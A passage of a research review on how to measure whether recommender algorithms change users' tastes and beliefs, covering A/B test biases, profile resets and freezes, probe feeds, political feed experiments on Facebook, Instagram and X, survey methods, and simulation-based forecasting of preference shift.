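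Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, trained TikTok accounts to show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They then copied each account by replaying its history, so that several copies started with equivalent profiles. Some copies skipped videos on the topic and others marked them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how many of these videos appeared, and marking them usually worked better. But when copies began watching the topic again, it often came to dominate their feeds. TikTok may have kept a record of the old interest or quickly learned it again.

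Bots have no tastes that could change, so these experiments measure only the recommender's behaviour. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that bots following a real person's viewing history watched more partisan videos than bots that switched to following recommendations, and they attribute the difference to the person's own preferences. But that person had already been using YouTube, and its earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences.

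### When the groups train each other's recommender

Users' profiles differ after a test, but a profile is only one input to a model that the platform usually trains on everyone's data. If readers on a new ranking click on a lot of alarming stories, the shared model may learn that such stories get clicks and show more of them to the control group. Both groups then get more alarming news, so the difference between them understates the new ranking's effect on people.

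Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a test that boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. In the countries without the boost, people engaged more with recent content the more their country's viewing habits overlapped with those of the countries with it. Leaked training data would produce this pattern, though the researchers note that the comparison isn't fully rigorous.

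The sleep-reminder experiment has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues expect that any leakage moved the control group in the same direction as the treated group, which would make their estimates too low. They also think the leakage was small, because only a tenth of users were treated.

One remedy is to train each version only on data from its own group. Brennan and colleagues point out that both versions then have less data and may get worse by different amounts, which creates a new bias. Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, add in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that separate training can be prohibitively expensive. Another remedy is to assign whole clusters of similar users, such as countries, to one version. This keeps more of the data together but gives less precise results, and some leakage between clusters remains.

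If a test uses a separate model for each group, both groups need to go back to a single model before the evaluator compares them in the post-period. Otherwise, a difference in clicks could come from the readers, their profiles or the models.

### Resetting or freezing profiles

The simplest way to remove the difference in profiles is to delete every profile when the test ends. The recommender then has no history for either group, so any early difference in clicks must come from the readers.

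The comparison is reliable only briefly. If readers in one group click on more crime stories, their new profiles soon reflect this and the two groups' feeds diverge again. YouTube's sidebar adapted to a bot's new behaviour after only about 30 videos, which suggests that the comparison might work for just a single session after a reset.

Freezing the profiles avoids this. The platform saves a copy of every profile before the test, restores the copies afterwards and stops updating them while it measures clicks. Random assignment makes the two sets of saved profiles alike on average, so the groups get similar feeds during the freeze. Some recommenders also use a user's latest clicks directly, and the platform would have to hide those as well. In the sleep-reminder experiment, restoring the profiles from before the campaign would have directly tested whether the users had changed. If the treated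 users had still stayed up later than the control group, the data the recommender collected about them during the campaign could not have been the reason.

However, using an old profile can hide a new taste. If a reader has come to like crime stories but recommendations based on her saved profile rarely include them, she has few chances to click on one.

Platforms' public reset buttons are not a good substitute. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) describes a button that clears users' recommendations but keeps the accounts they follow unless they choose to unfollow them. Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, describe a similar "refresh" that leaves followed accounts and settings alone. According to an expert interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation, TikTok's refresh doesn't delete any stored data, and old interests can return after a while. People who use these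 buttons are also likely to be unhappy with their feeds, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading.

### Showing everyone the same stories

A probe feed removes the recommender from the measurement. The evaluator picks a set of stories in advance and shows it to both groups in an order that doesn't depend on anyone's profile. If the long-exposed readers click on more of the crime stories in this set, the difference can't be due to the choice of stories or their position.

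The probe stories should be new to everyone, because a reader won't usually click on something she has already read. They should cover the categories in which the evaluator expects a change, with local and non-local crime kept separate. It is better to show them together at the start of a session than to scatter them through the ordinary feed. A crime story may stand out among science stories but be easy to ignore among twenty other crime stories, so responses to scattered probes would still depend on the user's profile, which determines the stories around them. The platform should keep the responses out of the training data.

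A probe feed doesn't have to be long. An evaluator needs about 15,000 story views in each group, or 750 readers seeing 20 stories each, to have a good chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 11%. The real number would be higher because clicks by the same reader tend to be similar. Detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points would take about a hundred times as many views.

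Twenty stories chosen without regard to a reader's interests are not much like her normal feed, though, so her response to them may reveal little about what happens once a recommender starts catering to a changed taste. A difference in clicks could also still come from either preferences or beliefs, which is a reason to add a questionnaire.

### Crossing past exposure with the profile

An evaluator could vary both readers and profiles to learn how much of a lasting difference comes from each. No published trial appears to have done this with real users, so what follows is a proposal.

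Half of the readers spend twelve weeks on ranking A and half on ranking B. Then everyone gets ranking A for a week with frozen profiles. Within each half, the evaluator randomly gives some readers a profile built under A and the others a profile built under B. The results might be:

| | Profile built under A | Profile built under B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader spent twelve weeks on A | 10.0% | 10.5% |
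| Reader spent twelve weeks on B | 11.0% | 12.0% |

An ordinary post-period would compare only the 10% with the 12% and find a lasting effect of two points. The other two groups show what it consists of:

- The user effect is $11.0 - 10.0 = 1.0$ point. These readers have different pasts but the same type of profile.
- The profile effect is $10.5 - 10.0 = 0.5$ points. Here the pasts are the same and the profiles differ.
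- The interaction is $12.0 - 11.0 - 10.5 + 10.0 = 0.5$ points. This is the extra gain when a changed reader gets a profile that has changed with her.

The interaction cannot be attributed to the change in the user or the change in the recommender alone. The reader's past makes a difference of 1.0 point with a profile built under A and 1.5 points with one built under B. Reporting only one figure would hide that the effect of a changed taste depends on whether the recommender serves it.

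It is hard to give a reader a profile from a history she never had. One way is to find groups of four readers with very similar histories before the test, put two on each ranking, and exchange profiles afterwards. Everyone should get a borrowed profile, including readers whose new profile comes from someone on the same ranking. Suppose instead that readers in the 10% and 12% groups kept their own profiles, and that borrowing lowered each of the other two figures by 0.25 points because a borrowed profile never fits quite as well. Without that reduction, the two middle figures would have been 11.25% and 10.75%, and the interaction would be $12.0 - 11.25 - 10.75 + 10.0 = 0$, so the borrowing would account for the whole measured interaction.

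Kaplan and colleagues used a similar design when they copied accounts, which kept the profile the same while the behaviour varied. This works for bots because a program can replay a history exactly. People can't be copied, so a trial with real readers has to compare large groups of similar people.

In this example, detecting the interaction would take about 64 times as many readers as detecting the two-point total. The interaction is only a quarter of that total, and its margin of error is twice that of a simple comparison between two halves of the same sample, because it combines the errors of four small groups. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether readers have changed could leave out the profiles built under B and compare the 10% group with the 11% group.

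### What it costs the people in the trial

Even a temporary loss of personalisation can reduce sales. Harvard Business Review's *What If All Personal-Data Use Were Banned?* (2024) describes an experiment with more than 500,000 customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Researchers removed all personal data from the recommendations shown to half of them, and purchases fell by 81%. A reset should reduce sales less because the recommender can start learning again at once, but a freeze that began with empty profiles would be closer to the Alibaba case. Restoring old profiles would lose fewer sales than starting with empty ones.

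A reset may also lose users years of small corrections stored in their profiles, and EMARKETER's *Instagram announces feature to change content recommendation algorithms* notes that Instagram's reset can't be undone. If a reset also deleted what a person had asked not to see, someone trying to give up gambling might find betting videos back in the feed. Others might welcome a way out of a topic they had tired of. In either case, the reset could itself change people's tastes, so both groups need the same reset. The platform should keep the original profiles and restore them when the trial ends.

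Borrowed profiles also create a privacy risk, because a feed can reveal what the profile's owner has been reading about. Someone who suddenly gets stories about a particular illness may guess that the owner has it. Averaging the profiles of many similar readers would reduce this risk, but the averaged profile would fit less well. The platform should also ask people before it puts them in such a trial, which it can do without telling them which ranking or profile they will get. Assigning volunteers at random keeps the comparison between groups fair, but people who agree to have their feeds rearranged may be less attached to them than those who refuse.

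## What do studies that question users directly show?

An evaluator who gives everyone the same stories and comparable profiles still learns only what people click on. The evaluator has to ask readers whether they now think crime is rising, or how much they would miss crime stories if the app dropped them. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different feeds and then asked them about things the platform's log does not record.

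Most of these experiments are about politics. They most often measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the opposing one. This is a feeling about other people rather than a preference for a type of content, so the experiments provide much more evidence about political opinions and feelings than about tastes.

### The 2020 election experiments

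During the 2020 US election, academics and researchers at Meta ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform over three months. Those with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on Facebook and 11% less on Instagram, but surveys found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation over policy issues or political knowledge.

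The researchers designed the experiment to detect effects on affective polarisation as small as 0.032 standard deviations. People rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on a "feeling thermometer". If the standard deviation of their answers is about 20 degrees, an effect of that size is roughly two thirds of a degree.

The chronological feed changed several things whose effects may have cancelled out. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) notes that the feed increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two thirds but cut uncivil content by almost half. People also spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, whose algorithms the experiment did not control.

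In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts down the feed if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. Over three months, such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. Among 23,377 users, this had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. For affective polarisation, the smallest effect the experiment could detect was 0.019 standard deviations.

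The treated users became more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they saw. This may simply be because the posts that still reached them after the demotion were the most appealing ones, and the survey showed no sign that anyone's political views had changed. An evaluator with only click data might have concluded that seeing fewer such posts had made users want them more.

The clearest hint of an effect on beliefs came from an experiment that removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to Iyer, this had no detectable effect on polarisation, but participants without reshares knew less about recent news, by about 0.07 standard deviations. That difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero once the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users.

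In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid randomly chosen users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Even this made little or no difference to users' political views, their opinions of opposing parties or their beliefs about election fraud. But in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues report that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, compared with people who had deactivated for only one week.

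### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiments took an algorithm, or some of its output, away from people who had often used it for years. In the summer of 2023, X let its users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so researchers could also study what happens when people start using the algorithm. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

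The algorithm changed the political opinions of these users, who had previously used the chronological feed. Those assigned to it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the questions about policies and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

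Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The same index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the effect of switching it on. This comparison included three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain the null result.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% of the feed against 14.6%) and more posts from political activists, and people newly switched to it began following conservative activists. People who leave the algorithmic feed keep getting posts from the accounts they found there until they unfollow them, so they have little reason to change their opinions back.

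Some of the difference lies in the list of accounts a user follows, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to either the user or the recommender. She chose those accounts, so the list partly reflects her tastes, but it also determines what she sees next. Resetting her profile without changing the list would not remove the list's effect on what she sees.

The experiment is good evidence that a real feed algorithm can change what people believe about current events. It is weaker evidence about the effects of optimising for clicks. X's algorithm favoured posts that got many more likes and comments, but the conservative lean may have had other causes, and the researchers note that such effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. Participants answered the final survey while still using their assigned feeds, so the results do not show how long the new opinions would have lasted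 if participants had switched feeds and followed different accounts.

The comparison between switching on and switching off has a weakness too. People had chosen their original feeds, and those who chose the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much their members like to control what they see.

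### Reranking hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the position of one type of post rather than switching a whole algorithm on or off. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a language model, which flagged any political post that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

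The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. After three days without changes, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. Reducing exposure made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on the 100-degree thermometer, and increasing it made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarisation.

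The researchers also asked questions inside the feed, just after the place where a flagged post was or would have been. People who saw fewer flagged posts reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported similar increases. The differences were not significant in the final survey, where people reported how often they had felt these emotions over the past week. The change in warmth towards the other party still showed in that survey, but people took it only a day after the experiment ended.

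Neither change had a significant effect on visits, time spent, reposts or likes. An A/B test that recorded only these measures would probably have missed the shift in people's feelings about their opponents. This is consistent with an unrewarded change, meaning one that doesn't increase engagement, although 1,256 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Much shorter exposures have had little effect on opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a video site like YouTube and altered YouTube's real recommendations to be either balanced or slanted. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slanted recommendations had limited effects on policy views. The researchers take this as evidence against popular theories of algorithmic polarisation, but note that academic experiments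 cannot feasibly detect very small effects.

### Can the null and positive results both be right?

The table compares the main experiments on feeds. Its last column gives the smallest true effect that each experiment would have had about an 80% chance of detecting. For the experiments on X, that effect is 2.8 times the standard error implied by the published results.

| Change to the feed | People | Length | Effect found | Smallest detectable effect |
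|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | None on affective polarisation | 0.032 s.d. |
| A third fewer like-minded posts, Facebook (Nyhan and colleagues) | 23,377 | 3 months | None on affective polarisation | 0.019 s.d. |
| Algorithm on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | About 1,200 | 7 weeks | 0.12 s.d. on political opinions | 0.12 s.d. |
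| Algorithm off, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | About 3,800 | 7 weeks | None on political opinions | 0.06 s.d. |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer | 2.8 degrees |
| More hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder | 3.3 degrees |

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they differ in what they changed and measured. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions on any of the three platforms. Switching it on at X changed opinions about current events, but not affective polarisation or which party people supported. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas views on a recent prosecution or a foreign war are less settled.

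The reranking experiment did change affective polarisation. It removed about 91% of a type of hostile post that had made up 10.6% of people's feeds. The Facebook experiment with like-minded sources reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%. If warmth changes in proportion to the drop in hostile posts as a share of the feed, and the two definitions of hostility are roughly comparable, the Facebook experiment would have made people less than a tenth of a degree warmer, a change too small for any experiment in the table to detect.

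The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. In 2020, about 7% of the typical Facebook user's feed was political. The figure was 32% for participants in the reranking experiment, whom the researchers had screened to make sure they saw at least some politics. Facebook had also taken steps to reduce partisan content before the 2020 experiments began, so their control groups may have seen less of it than usual.

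The shortest of these field experiments found an effect and the two longest did not, so duration explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Duration could still matter over years. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the cumulative effects of earlier Facebook use, and that increasing like-minded posts might do more harm than reducing them does good. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction.

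Chance may also have exaggerated the positive results. The estimates from the reranking experiment are smaller than the effects it could reliably detect. If reducing hostile posts made people only one degree warmer, the estimate would have had to be nearly two degrees to be statistically significant. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the results, because the two halves of the experiment moved in opposite directions as predicted and the in-feed answers agree. But the true effect could easily be half the published one.

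A null result can still be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. By one widely used measure, affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, an average of about 0.03 a year. An effect just below what the 2020 experiments could detect would be similar in size to one year of that rise. Stray and colleagues tested alternative rankings for six months, and these reduced polarisation by about the same amount.

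### Asking people what they want to see

The experiments so far asked users about politics, but others ask about the content itself. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. They showed users posts from both versions of their feed and asked how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see it.

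Anger appeared in 62% of the political posts that Twitter's algorithm chose, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility to a political out-group appeared in 46%, compared with 38%. Users said the posts the algorithm chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer its political choices to the chronological ones. The researchers then ranked the posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, because people tended not to want posts from their opponents.

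This shows that engagement and stated preference differed at one moment, possibly because impulse conflicts with considered choice, but not that anyone's preferences had changed. To test for change, researchers could randomly assign users to one of the two rankings for several months, then ask both groups the same questions about the same new posts. The answers would also help with a problem in ranking by stated preference, because users' old feeds may have shaped what they say they want.

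*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, measured how much users would have to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. In 2022, the researchers recruited 53,166 users in 13 countries and gave them incentivised choices, in which people choose between the service and a sum of money knowing that their choice may be carried out. The study used a holdout that Facebook had kept since 2013, in which a random 0.5% of users saw no adverts and did not know it.

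Users who saw adverts valued Facebook at $31.04 a month, compared with $31.95 for users who saw none. The difference was not significant, and the experiment could have detected a difference of $3.18, about 10% of the service's value. Yet the users with adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. An evaluator who looked only at time would have concluded that adverts made the service considerably worse for people, a harm that the valuations did not show.

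Collis and colleagues suggest that the benefits of adverts, such as learning about useful products, may cancel out the annoyance. People might also have got used to whichever version they had. After nine years without adverts, a user may no longer value their absence. The valuation covers Facebook as a whole, so it could also stay the same if a user had come to value one kind of post more and another less.

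Valuations can change much faster than this. After the four-week Facebook deactivation of 2018, people used Facebook less and valued it less, according to the abstract quoted in *Effects of social media on well-being* (2020). They may have found life without Facebook better than they expected, which would be a change in belief, or they may have lost some of their taste for it. A single price can't distinguish the two, but an evaluator could do so by asking people, before and after the break, how they expect to feel during a month without Facebook.

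### When the recommender influences the answer

Many services show users a predicted rating for an item and later ask for their own. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether the predicted rating affects the one users give. In three laboratory experiments, they showed people artificially high or low predictions for television programmes or jokes and asked them to rate each item straight after seeing it.

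People's ratings moved towards the prediction they were shown, an effect called anchoring. The shift grew in proportion to how far the researchers had altered the prediction, and it also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was. This dependence on perceived reliability suggests that people treated the prediction as information about the item rather than merely echoing a number they had just seen.

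Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would give a programme 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but the service displays 4.5. If the display pulls her rating a third of the way towards it, she gives 3.5. The error has fallen from 1.5 stars to 1, and her profile now includes a rating that the service partly created. If the service trains on such ratings, its next prediction for a similar programme will also be too high.

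The experiments cannot fully show whether the high prediction changed what people felt or only what they reported. Someone who expects a joke to be good may find it funnier, or may find it no funnier but still rate it higher because she doubts her own judgement. The experiments also collected ratings immediately, so they provide little evidence about whether a change in taste would last. An evaluator who wants to avoid anchoring should collect ratings without showing predictions, or at least hide the predictions from a random group and compare the answers.

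### Demand effects and drop-out

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what researchers hope to find and adjust their answers. The best protection is to keep participants from knowing what has changed. In the reranking experiment, 74.2% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking".

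Participants in the other X experiment knew which feed they were using because they had to select it themselves. A demand effect could explain the results only if participants had guessed that the researchers were interested in views on Ukraine and Trump, and which way the researchers expected those views to shift. That seems unlikely, though some may have answered questions about their use of X with their assigned feed in mind.

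Drop-out is harder to prevent, because people who dislike their new feed are more likely to leave the study. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who kept their existing feed. The researchers used Lee bounds to check how much this difference could affect the results. This method removes answers from the group that lost fewer people until equal shares of both groups remain, once by removing the highest answers and once by removing the lowest, and recalculates the effect each time.

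With these figures, the method would remove about 2.3% of the answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, this could move the average by at most about 0.06 standard deviations, half the main effect of 0.12. The researchers conclude that drop-out did not produce their results. If drop-out had differed by 10 percentage points, the same calculation would have given bounds too wide to detect an effect of this size.

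### When the standard of judgement moves

A person's answer depends on how she feels and on what she takes the scale to mean. Response shift is a change in how she interprets the scale that accompanies a change in how she feels. Sprangers and Schwartz set out the idea in 1999 for research on patients' quality of life, and described three forms. People may recalibrate, so that a 7 no longer means what it did. They may also change their priorities among the things a question covers, or come to understand the question differently.

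Suppose a news app asks a reader to rate her interest in crime stories from 0 to 10, and she answers 4. Twelve weeks later, after a lot of crime news, she is much more interested, but she has also discovered podcasts and forums full of people who follow every trial. She answers 4 again because she is comparing herself with them, so the survey shows no change.

A recommender can change how people use a survey's scale. Someone who has read a week of vicious posts about the opposing party might call her feelings "cold" when she would previously have called the same feelings "neutral". The survey could then show a change when only her use of the scale has changed, or it could miss a real change in taste. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because if only one ranking leads readers to forums with such posts, only that group's use of the scale will change.

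One remedy is to collect a retrospective baseline by asking the reader, at the end of the study, how interested she was twelve weeks earlier, judged by the standard she uses now. If she answered 4 at both the start and the end but now rates her earlier interest as 2, the change on her current scale is $4 - 2 = 2$ points instead of $4 - 4 = 0$. The original 4 and the retrospective 2 both describe her interest at the start, so the difference between them estimates how far her standard moved.

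The weakness of this method is that people often infer how they used to feel from how they feel now and from whether they think they have changed. A reader who believes that apps make people obsessive may remember being less interested than she was. Asking both groups the same question corrects for memory errors that they share, but not for those that the new ranking causes.

Another remedy is to have people rate a fictional person, which political scientists call an anchoring vignette. The app could describe someone who reads two crime stories a day and ask the reader how interested that person is in crime. If her rating later falls from 6 to 4 while the description stays the same, her standard has probably moved by two points. This method doesn't depend on her memory, but it assumes that she judges the fictional person by the same standard as herself.

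Incentivised choices measure value in money instead of on verbal scales, and a dollar means much the same at the start and the end of a study. An evaluator could offer readers different sums to let the app hide all crime stories for a week, and carry out some of their choices. If readers on the new ranking demanded more money, they would have come to value those stories more or to expect more from them. But such measurements need many people. The Facebook study could detect a 10% difference in value with about 53,000 users, so detecting a 1% difference would take about five million.

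The surveys described above mostly took place while people still had their assigned feeds or within a day of losing them, so they can't separate a lasting change from a reaction to that week's posts. Repeating the same questions several weeks after everyone returns to the same feed would give passing reactions time to fade. The evaluator would also have to record which accounts people had followed in the meantime because, as the X experiment shows, those accounts could keep the groups' answers different.

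### Written preferences as a measure

People can describe in their own words what they want to see, instead of choosing a number. Language models have made these descriptions much more useful to recommenders. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways of representing a person's preferences: a record of the items she has interacted with, a free-form text about her tastes, and a table of features that a language model extracts from that text.

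For users with little history, text gave substantially better predictions than collaborative filtering, which relies on the behaviour of people with similar records. The text predictions remained competitive as histories grew. The table kept most of the text's predictive value, and combinations of all three representations predicted best. Cruz and colleagues argue that people form preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves, and those features can be described directly in text.

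The success of the combinations matters most for measuring change, because it suggests that text contains information that interactions lack. For example, a reader can write that she opens crime stories because she is worried about her street and would rather read about science, which no click could show. But the comparison measures how well each representation predicts preferences, and a description can predict well on average while missing a gradual change in one person.

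It also matters who wrote the profile. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most research on written profiles has generated them from reviews or interaction histories. A profile that a language model writes from clicks has the same ambiguity as the clicks. If the model writes that a reader "enjoys crime stories", it has guessed at a motive that the click log does not record.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that treats inferred and declared interests differently. It keeps an inferred interest only if enough of the user's past activity supports it, and separately lets the user review whether the description is right. An interest the user declares needs no such support, since it may be too new to show in her behaviour. An evaluator looking for second-order change would want to keep records of both kinds of interest and note when they begin to differ.

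Spotify has deployed generated, written taste profiles to millions of users. *Textual User Taste* (2026) reports that the profiles respond well to positive requests but have trouble with negation and short-term changes. An evaluator who used such profiles to measure changes in what users want might therefore misread "less crime, please" or miss a taste that appeared last month.

During 2026, platforms also gave users more ways to state their preferences. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that in October Facebook introduced controls that let users describe their interests in their own words, and that Threads lets people address its algorithm in a public post. Instagram and TikTok offer controls over topics. The platforms generally combine these requests with what they infer from behaviour, so Trattner asks what happens when a person requests one thing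 and then clicks on another.

The requests will give platforms a large new record of what people say they want, but that record alone would be a poor measure of how their wants change. People who use the controls, like those who press a reset button, are not typical users. A request also depends on what the feed contains. A reader may ask for fewer crime stories because her interest has fallen, or because the app has started showing her twice as many though her interest is unchanged. The request then changes her feed, which may change her tastes.

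An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by asking a random sample of users in each group to describe their ideal feed at the start and end of a test, and by not giving the answers to the recommender. Users' answers depend less on what they have just been shown when the question is about a complete feed instead of what they want more or less of. People often forget to mention things in these descriptions, so a few standard follow-up questions would help.

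Researchers then have to turn the texts into numbers. If they use a language model, the same version should score all the descriptions together, with names and dates removed, because an update to the model between the two dates could look like a change in the readers. Asking some people to write a second description a few days after the first would show how much the scores vary when tastes have had little time to change. Readers who have spent months with crime news may also describe it more vividly because they have learned more words for it, which could raise their scores even if their preference hasn't grown. Offering the same readers a real choice between crime stories and other stories would help to distinguish a stronger preference from a larger vocabulary.

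## Can a model of the user forecast the change before deployment?

Experiments can detect a change in users only after a recommender has changed some of them. A company that could forecast the change could reject a harmful recommender before anyone used it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to make this forecast from the logs that platforms already keep. They train a model of how users' preferences develop, then run the new recommender on simulated users.

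### Preferences as a hidden state

In this method, each user has an internal state $z_t$, which contains her preferences $u_t$ and whatever else affects her later behaviour, such as what she expects the app to show her. At each step, the recommender shows her a list of items, called a slate ($s_t$), and she chooses one ($x_t$). The probability of her next state, $P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t, s_t)$, depends on her current state and the slate. The platform records the slates and choices but cannot observe the state, so the model is a type of hidden Markov model.

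Standard methods can learn both how a hidden state changes and how it produces behaviour. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the best-known one requires linear changes and a known number of hidden quantities, and neither condition is likely to hold for real people. They therefore assume a rule for how preferences produce behaviour and learn only how preferences change. The rule is a logit model, adjusted so that users choose a type of item more often when the slate contains more of it.

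For a news app, the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect logs of slates and choices, ideally from several past recommenders.
2. Train a neural network that takes a reader's history and gives a probability for each set of preferences she might now have.
3. Use the choice rule to turn these into probabilities for the items in her next slate, and adjust the network so that the choices readers really made become more likely.
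4. To make a forecast, let the new recommender pick a slate, draw a choice from the model, add both to the reader's history, and repeat.
5. Simulate many such futures and average the preferences at each step.

The calculation in step 3 is

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}, \text{history}) = \sum_{u} P(x_{t+1}\mid u, s_{t+1})\,P(u \mid \text{history}).$$

Suppose the network estimates a 70% chance that a reader has a strong taste for crime stories and a 30% chance that the taste is weak. Suppose also that, under the choice rule, a reader with a strong taste picks the crime story from the next slate 80% of the time, and a reader with a weak taste picks it 30% of the time. The predicted chance that this reader picks it is then $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 65\%$. If readers with similar histories pick it more often than that, training will raise the 70% estimate.

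The network can learn about change because readers have different histories. If readers who have seen many crime stories later choose them more often than similar readers who have seen fewer, the network learns to raise its estimate of a reader's taste for crime stories as the reader sees more of them. The same pattern could make the estimate wrong if the old recommenders used information missing from the logs, such as where a reader lives.

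A forecast that starts from readers' current preferences misses any changes that earlier recommenders have already caused. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second network that uses a reader's later choices to estimate her preferences at the start of her log. The model can then simulate how those preferences would have developed if she had used a different recommender from then on.

### A test on simulated users

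Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they would know everyone's true preferences. Each user's preferences were a point on a circle, and everyone started near 130 degrees. The rule for how preferences change was adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. Users move towards tastes they expect future slates to satisfy, but they also give weight to what they value now.

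The researchers deliberately gave recommenders an incentive to shift these users. Users choose more consistently in some parts of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

The logs contained 10,000 10-step trajectories from a mixture of recommenders. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of them and used the rest to check it. The network predicted users' next preferences almost as well as a calculation using the simulation's exact rules, even when the network's choice rule was somewhat wrong. It also roughly reproduced how preferences drift under a random recommender, which was absent from its training data.

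The researchers then trained several recommenders directly on the simulated users and used three measures to score the items those users chose. The first, engagement, is the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, $x_t^\top u_t$. The second uses her initial preferences instead, and the third uses the preferences she would have developed under a random recommender. The combined score is the sum of all three.

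Suppose a reader now values crime stories at 0.9. She valued them at 0.2 when she joined, and after the same period with a random recommender she would have valued them at 0.4. A crime story adds $0.9 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5$ to the combined score. A science story with corresponding values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 adds 1.6. A recommender trained on the combined score would slightly favour science, even though she now much prefers crime stories.

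The penalised versions in the table trained on this combined score, and the others on engagement alone. The figures are totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories:

| Items valued by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalised myopic | Penalised long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
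| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training produced 31% more engagement than myopic training, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Its combined score was 35% lower than that of myopic training. The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30% and raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05.

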